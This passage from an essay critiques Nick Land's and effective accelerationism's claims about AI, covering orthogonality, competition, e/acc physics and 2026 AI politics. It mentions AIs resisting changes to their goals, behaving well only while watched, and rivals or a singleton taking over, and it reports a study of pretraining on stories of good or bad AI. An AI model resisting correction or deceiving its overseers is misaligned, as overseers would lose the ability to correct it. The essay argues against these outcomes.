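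Omohundro argued that an AI will usually try to keep its present goals, and this item on his list counts directly against Land's argument. An AI that wants paperclips can foresee that fewer will exist if it stops wanting them, so its current goal gives it a reason to resist the change. Land expected a growing intelligence to discard the purposes its makers gave it, but the drives he relied on give it a reason to keep them. This is also why alignment researchers worry about getting the goals wrong the first time.

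The historical premise is stronger. Land wrote, "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value," where "terminal" is the usual word for "final". Sweetness once marked food worth eating, and people now want sweets even when they don't need food. Affection for children helped genes spread, and people now love adopted children. Pollack, a conservative blogger who disliked the conclusion, thought this premise might well be true.

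But it supports the thesis Land was attacking. If evolution selected only for spreading genes and produced animals that care about music, justice and other people's children, then intelligent minds can acquire final values that nobody would have guessed from the process that made them. Parents who learn how their love evolved don't start to see it as merely a means of spreading genes. In another post, "Stupid Monsters", Land cited evolution's failure to make human beings care about their genes as evidence that nobody could fix an AI's goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, cites the same failure as a reason to expect alignment to be difficult. The example supports Yudkowsky's conclusion at least as well as Land's, and it does not suggest that an AI will end up wanting intelligence.

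Pollack also saw that if no purpose stands above nature, as Land's naturalism implies, then no purpose obliges anyone to side with the machines, and chose to stay "with the monkeys".

### Would the self-improver win?

Land's case depends most heavily on competition. Suppose two AIs start at equal size. One puts all its gains into improving itself and grows by 10 per cent a round, while the other diverts a tenth of its gains to some outside goal and grows by 9 per cent. After 50 rounds the first has 61 per cent of their combined power, and after 500 it has 99 per cent. Even a small diversion, kept up for long enough, leaves the second AI with almost none of the combined power, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a well-meaning AI can compete with ruthless ones.

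If the second AI cares about its goal over the long run, though, it can reinvest everything now, grow at the same 10 per cent, and spend the proceeds on that goal once it is safe. Land himself insisted that self-improvement is useful for almost any goal, so an AI with an outside goal has the same reason to improve itself. Competition then removes impatient AIs and leaves patient ones with many different goals. Land's argument keeps some of its force for goals that need protecting in the meantime, such as keeping present-day human beings alive, because waiting does not help with those.

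Land's prediction also depends on continued competition. If one AI or one government gains enough power to stop rivals from arising, selection among them ends, and the winner can spend its resources on any goal. The prediction holds for a world of many uncontrolled rivals, but Land gave no good reason why the world must remain like that.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, accepted much of Land's picture of competition but drew the opposite conclusion. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) he borrowed a story about a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm costs every farm a dollar a month, so none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. Then one farmer switches his off. He makes $999 and the others make $699, which gives them a reason to copy him until the lake is foul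 again, though no one wanted that. Alexander thought that competition could similarly wear away everything people value, and that the only lasting escape was to put something with human values in charge of the competition, probably an AI.

Alexander took the danger Land described as the reason alignment mattered. But his solution depends entirely on the values of one very powerful system, and if its makers get those values wrong, there may be no rival left to correct it.

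### Gandhi and the intelligence pill

In "Will-to-Think", probably the best of these posts, Land put competition aside and argued about what a thinking being ought to want. He started from alignment researchers' story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill. He refuses because he does not want people killed and knows the pill would lead him to kill them. The researchers said an AI would protect its goals in the same way.

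Land thought the story too easy, because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill would do. He asked whether Gandhi should take a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could not predict, since only the more intelligent Gandhi could follow the reasoning. For Land this came down to asking, "Is there anything we trust above intelligence". He called answering yes "self-destructively contradictory", because anyone who thinks about whether to trust thinking has already begun to trust it.

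But Gandhi has more than two options. As one critical reader of the post pointed out, he could look for a way to become more intelligent that put his values at less risk. He could first work out what it would mean for values to improve and not merely change, or study which methods of thinking tend to reach sound conclusions. He could also take a quarter of the pill and see how it affected him.

Even if there is only one pill, Gandhi can refuse it without contradicting himself. Suppose the good he can do now counts as 1, and the pill would raise it to 3 if he kept his concern for other people and cut it to 0 if he lost that concern. If the chance of losing it is one in two, the pill yields 1.5 on average and he should take it. If the chance is four in five, it yields 0.6 and he should refuse. Land would object, correctly, that Gandhi cannot know the odds, but not knowing them does not make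 them favorable, and it is a reason to go slowly.

Land moved from trusting thought to trusting whichever mind thinks the most. But Gandhi can fully trust his own reasoning and still conclude that some smarter being, including a future version of himself, would be dangerous.

Land is partly right. People do change their values by thinking, often for the better, and it would be foolish to fix a powerful machine's goals to the opinions of any one year. But alignment researchers had also recognized this. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

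### Between orthogonal and diagonal

Jessica Taylor, another former MIRI researcher, gave Land his most sympathetic technical reading in 2024. She thought "Will-to-Think" defeated the loose version of orthogonality, in which human values are already complete and intelligence only has to carry them out. A rabbit, she argued, has no preference about how the stars are arranged, because it cannot represent the question. Humans are similarly placed with respect to the distant future, and would have to think before they had any values that applied to it.

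Her own argument is about consistency. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. A trader can charge it a penny each time it swaps one drink for another it prefers, and repeat the cycle until the agent has no money. Decision theorists call this a money pump. An agent with fully consistent preferences is immune, but finding and removing every inconsistency takes so much computation that only very intelligent agents could come near it. The structure of an agent's goals therefore depends partly on its intelligence, so the two are not orthogonal.

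But consistency rules out very little, since an agent can consistently want paperclips. Land had described his own view as diagonal, meaning that intelligence and purpose rise together. Taylor concluded that both views were wrong and that the truth was oblique, somewhere between them.

This seems right, but it supports Land less than it may appear to. Bostrom had written "more or less any" goal, which allows for exceptions, such as goals that a simple mind can't hold. Taylor did not doubt that something very close to a perfectly consistent paperclip maximiser was possible in theory, but she was less sure that anyone could build one. She agreed with Land most clearly about the near future. She argued that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser would both begin by turning most of the Earth into computers and harvesting the Sun, and might not differ much until millions of years later. She thought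 the friendly one might first copy people into simulations, which would matter a great deal to anyone alive at the time.

### Winning and being right

Land returned to the theme of competition at the end of "Will-to-Think". In his view, some people will put thought first, others will refuse, and the two groups share no authority that could settle the matter. He therefore asked, "Who's going to win?" He expected the first group to win, and also argued that "only one side is able to think the problem through without subverting itself".

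Winning would not show that they were right. In another post, "Hell-Baked", Land claimed that everything of value has come out of the slaughter of natural selection. Even if that were true, selection also produces things without value, such as tapeworms. Believing that a bad outcome is certain is no reason to want it, and if the outcome is only likely, there is reason to resist it.

In "The Labor of the Inhuman", the philosopher Reza Negarestani argued that to be human is to be answerable to reasons, and that following them will require people to revise what they take a human being to be. He therefore agrees with Land that the present form of humanity is not sacred. But his *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy*, published by Triple Ampersand in December 2025, is a deliberately rude reply to Land. He justifies the rudeness by arguing that politeness amounts to complicity once a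 position "immunizes itself against reasons". The charge fits the end of "Will-to-Think" well, because Land, after asking people to trust thinking above everything else, leaves the question to whoever turns out to be stronger.

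## Effective accelerationism and its opposition to AI safety, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced a movement named "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several people responded by asking what it was, and that the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword". Longer texts followed in a newsletter. On 10 July Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), a co-founder who was also anonymous, published the main one, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

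The name "effective accelerationism" is a play on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many effective altruists think AI could end human life. In a live audio discussion with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Beff recalled that the founders had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and the "hallmonitor complex" (transcript at diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023).

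In December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. Verdon then gave a long interview to the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He is a physicist from Montreal who worked on quantum computing at Google, then left, moved back in with his parents, and founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware based on thermodynamics. He said he had opened the anonymous account to try out ideas and to relieve the pressure of answering for every public statement, and that he realised only afterwards how much that pressure had limited his thinking.

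### From heat to markets

The founders start from the fact that living things survive by taking in usable energy and giving off heat. The physicist Jeremy England had proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to settle into forms that absorb and shed it well. Beff and bayeslord concluded that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. They see evolution as one case of this and intelligence as a faster version, because a clever animal can find new resources within its own lifetime. They treat firms and states as larger organisms that compete in the same way, and call capitalism "a form of intelligence" because it moves resources towards the useful ones. In their view, greater intelligence makes it possible to find more energy, which in turn supports more intelligence.

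Verdon measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A civilisation at the first level uses as much power as its planet receives in sunlight, which for Earth is roughly 170,000 terawatts. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts. If its use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach the first level in about 460 years.

The word "exponentially" comes from a real theorem by Gavin Crooks, but the founders claim more than it proves. The theorem compares a process with the same process running backwards. If a process gives off heat equal to ten times *kT*, the typical energy of a molecule's random motion, then its reverse is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. That is why logs burn and ash never turns back into logs. The theorem does not rank all possible futures by how much heat they produce, because the odds of a future also depend on how easily matter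 can get there. Heat is also a poor guide to life, because a forest fire gives off energy much faster than a forest does.

Beff and bayeslord base their case for markets on a second theorem, by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which ties the speed of adaptation to variety. If half a population has two offspring each and the other half has four, the average is three. If offspring take after their parents, the next generation's average is about 3.33, whereas with no variety it would have stayed at three. Beff and bayeslord infer that regulators slow civilisation down, because they reduce variety and understand little of what they regulate. But "fitness" in the theorem only means whatever leaves more copies, which in a market is whatever sells.

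### Why grow?

The *Notes* say that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", but how matter tends to behave doesn't determine what people should want. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients go back into the soil. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a forum discussion, supporters tend to answer that nobody can fight the universe and win. But if nobody can, the movement has nothing to do, and Land had the same problem with inevitability in the 1990s.

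Verdon gave Fridman a better answer when he said that people already cherish life and consciousness, and that "the options are to grow or die". This version of the argument takes its values from people and uses physics only to work out how to serve them.

That makes "grow or die" a factual claim, and a doubtful one in the short run. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 400 million years without trying to capture more energy. Verdon is right that life must eventually leave the Earth to survive, but that need is distant enough to leave time for caution. Nick Bostrom made this point in his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste". If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of it, the same expected loss as a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. Someone who shares Verdon's hope that life will spread to the stars should therefore care far more about safety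 than about speed.

Verdon also prefers energy to happiness as a measure of progress because, he says, it "cannot be gamed". But energy can be gamed too, because a gigawatt used to heat an empty desert counts as much as one used to run hospitals.

### Whether the market would make AI safe

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the real dispute was over whether markets align AI by themselves. This seems right, and one can argue about it without appealing to thermodynamics.

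Verdon thinks markets encourage reliable AI because customers avoid unreliable products. He also thinks whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, and that independent auditors would emerge because buyers want proof of reliability. When Fridman raised the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over people, Verdon replied that people do the selecting by running the AIs that are useful to them, much as they once bred wolves into dogs.

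The reply works much better for harms to customers than for harms to everyone else. Liability only partly fixes this. Suppose a company worth $1 billion sells a product with a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected loss is at most $10 million. It has little reason to spend more than that on prevention. The dog comparison also assumes that the breeder can tell a tame animal from one that behaves well only while someone is watching.

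Verdon also argued to Fridman that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power", and that the darkest outcome would be a government and a few large companies with a monopoly on AI. This fear is reasonable and has more historical support than most predictions about AI. To prevent such a monopoly, Verdon wants to spread AI as widely as possible, including through open-source models. He compares this to error correction in quantum computers, which store each piece of information across many parts so that no local fault can destroy it.

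The comparison leaves out failures that happen together. The simplest error-correcting code stores a bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each copy fails independently 1 per cent of the time, the vote fails only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If the copies all fail together 1 per cent of the time, the vote also fails 1 per cent of the time, and the extra copies don't help. Spreading AI around protects against one corrupt company, but not against an engineered virus, which does not stay with whoever made it.

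Verdon refused to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people because, he said, society is too chaotic to predict. This reason is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same interview that the laws of physics make a "better and grander" future statistically likely.

There are good reasons to want AI sooner that don't depend on any of this. Suppose that having advanced AI a year earlier would save ten million people from disease. Counting only people now alive, that would justify accepting up to about one chance in 800 of killing everyone. Many people who favour speed think the added risk is below that, and many safety researchers think it is far above. Others worry about falling behind China, or about rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wants to speed up defensive technologies first. He calls this d/acc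 and argued for it against Verdon in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, an episode of the a16z crypto show that Andreessen's firm re-aired in April 2026.

### Set beside the CCRU

| Claim | Land and the CCRU | e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway feedback | Land's thresholds close in on a single date | Verdon expects exponential growth with no such date |
| Capital as intelligence | For Land, an inhuman intelligence that uses people up | A search process that helps civilisation grow |
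| Central control | A fortress that will fall | A design error, though Verdon accepts liability |
| Human beings | For Land, temporary material; for Plant, women escape along with machines | Free to merge with machines or live beside them |
| Mood | Dread mixed with delight | Optimism, partly as a technique |

Verdon's view of feedback differs from the one in "Meltdown". The thresholds in "Meltdown" imply growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date, which mathematicians call hyperbolic. Verdon told Fridman that he did not believe in "a hyperbolic singularity" and expected "one big exponential", which would get very large but remain finite on any date.

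Effective accelerationism and unconditional accelerationism hold nearly the same view of control. The *Notes* repeat the unconditional accelerationists' argument that society is too complex for anyone to steer. The argument is no stronger as an objection to a single safety rule than it was when the unconditional accelerationists made it.

Land and the effective accelerationists differ most on the future of people. Land wrote that nothing human would make it out of the near future. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is close to Land, but Verdon told Fridman that the likeliest future was one in which people augment themselves with AI. By July 2026, on the podcast Manifold, he expected every path to happen, including one that leads to machines with no tie to humanity, and was "at peace" with all of them. He also said he wanted to know how human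 culture might be aligned to the survival of machines, which is close to Land's concerns.

### How much of it comes from Land

The best evidence of Land's influence is in print. A footnote to the *Notes* credits Land with seeing capitalism as a form of intelligence. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and lists him, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen had certainly come across Land, but the list has more than fifty names, including Adam Smith and the fictional John Galt. It also includes Ada Lovelace, but not Plant, who wrote a book about her. Toscano (2026), in *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, gives more weight to another name on the list, the Italian futurist and fascist Filippo Marinetti.

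Andreessen also reversed the phrase's meaning by writing that "the techno-capital machine works for us", whereas Land had spent years arguing that people work for it.

Effective accelerationism also shares vocabulary with Land. The *Notes* look forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the first sentence of "Meltdown", and Verdon says "hyperstitious" and "deterritorialization" in ordinary conversation. Two people seldom come up with such words independently, but the words could have reached Verdon through years of use online, without his having read much Land. They are no evidence that he had read Plant, Fisher or the collective.

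The influence is weakest in the argument itself, where every step from England's physics to free markets would remain without the footnote. Supporters also trace e/acc to other sources. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* says its writer recognised in e/acc what he and others used to discuss on the extropian mailing lists, where libertarian enthusiasts for life extension and space travel met in the 1990s. The name Extropic also suggests this connection. *Merchants of Death*, a hostile article by Breland in *Mother Jones*, traces e/acc back to Land but adds that e/acc's proponents keep their distance from him.

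Land has not claimed the credit. In Compact's *The Faith of Nick Land* he says he has "no idea" how much influence he has in the technology industry and is not in regular contact with anyone there. He adds that the picture is "completely the other way", by which he means that the future is acting on him and on Silicon Valley alike, as he had already written in 1993. People have quoted this as a denial, but it is not evidence about who read whom. Judging by the documents, e/acc took a name, some phrases and one idea about capital from Land, and took its main argument from elsewhere.

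### Money and AI law

According to RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* (2026), the policy that follows from e/acc is deregulation of AI, nuclear power and nanotechnology. Andreessen has done the most to turn that policy into law. In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest AI models. Nancy Pelosi and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, who are not accelerationists, also opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

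In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and leading figures at OpenAI helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political funds that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started with $100 million and, according to Moore (2025) in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, aimed to defeat candidates who wanted stricter rules. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*). The network wants a single federal law that would override state AI laws, and Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, interpreted the spending as an attempt to block those state laws.

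The AI industry's super PACs did badly in the 2026 midterms. By late October they had changed tactics after a backlash in both parties, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. In November their biggest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, and so did most of the Republicans they backed, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put combined crypto and AI spending at $250 million and found that most of the money spent in competitive races went to losing candidates. By Gage's figures, the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on AI up to 6 November, compared with $44.4 million from groups that want more safety rules or are hostile to the AI companies. Voters also went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres.

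None of this tested support for e/acc. Gage classifies Leading the Future as "Tech Right", and its stated reasons, that regulation protects incumbents and helps China, are common ones. Its main demand, a federal override of state laws, even conflicts somewhat with the *Notes*. Beff and bayeslord praised the kind of variety that comes from fifty states trying fifty laws, and an override would end it by central decision. They could reply that an override would leave companies freer to vary, which is probably the variety they care about.

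In 2026, Verdon recorded the Manifold interview at a conference in Berkeley, in a building he called the heart of the rationalist community. He said he had come to debate the "doomers" and perhaps reach a synthesis. He opposes a pause in AI development, wants AI capabilities spread widely, and accuses the AI company Anthropic of building a "singleton", a single system powerful enough to dominate the rest.

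### Hyperstition comes back

Land meanwhile found his largest audience, and Spike Art Magazine described him as "suddenly everywhere". In 2025 the podcaster Conrad Flynn told Tucker Carlson, on one of America's most popular talk shows, that Land's ideas were "huge in Silicon Valley" and that AI developers were trying to conjure demons. D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes Flynn's summary of Land: "We are building the demons from the Book of Revelation with AI." Carlson also studied the numogram on air.

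Land's own claims were milder than his billing suggested. He told The Spectator that by "possession" he meant only that thoughts come from outside the self. He admitted to Compact that Donald Trump's return to power was not the future he had foreseen and had made him rethink his ideas. He was happier about language models, which people train rather than program, and counted them as a victory for the connectionist AI he had backed in "Meltdown".

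The CCRU's term "hyperstition" has spread further than the rest of its work. Verdon told Fridman that pessimism is "hyperstitious" because believing in a bad future makes it more likely, and on Manifold he said that people obsessed with AI doom help to cause it. Applied to people, this is the old idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Writing about AI doom could also help to cause it more directly, because language models learn from text, and a great deal of text is about AIs that turn on their makers.

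AI researchers have started to ask whether such stories shape the models trained on them, and some call the effect hyperstition. Scott Alexander doubted it, and joked that if it were true, someone could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about well-behaved AI. In 2025 he gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 to produce about five thousand such novels using AI.

In January 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues published a controlled test, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the text was about AI behaving well or badly. They described situations to each model and had it choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI cut that to 9 per cent, and adding documents about misbehaving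 AI raised it. The further training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened the effect but did not remove it.

The experiment tested small models by asking them questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still act differently when it has real tools and a long task. But the experiment suggests that Verdon is partly right about the mechanism. It doesn't support his advice that people should stop thinking about doom, because developers can add better stories to the training data, or leave out the frightening ones, while people go on discussing the danger.
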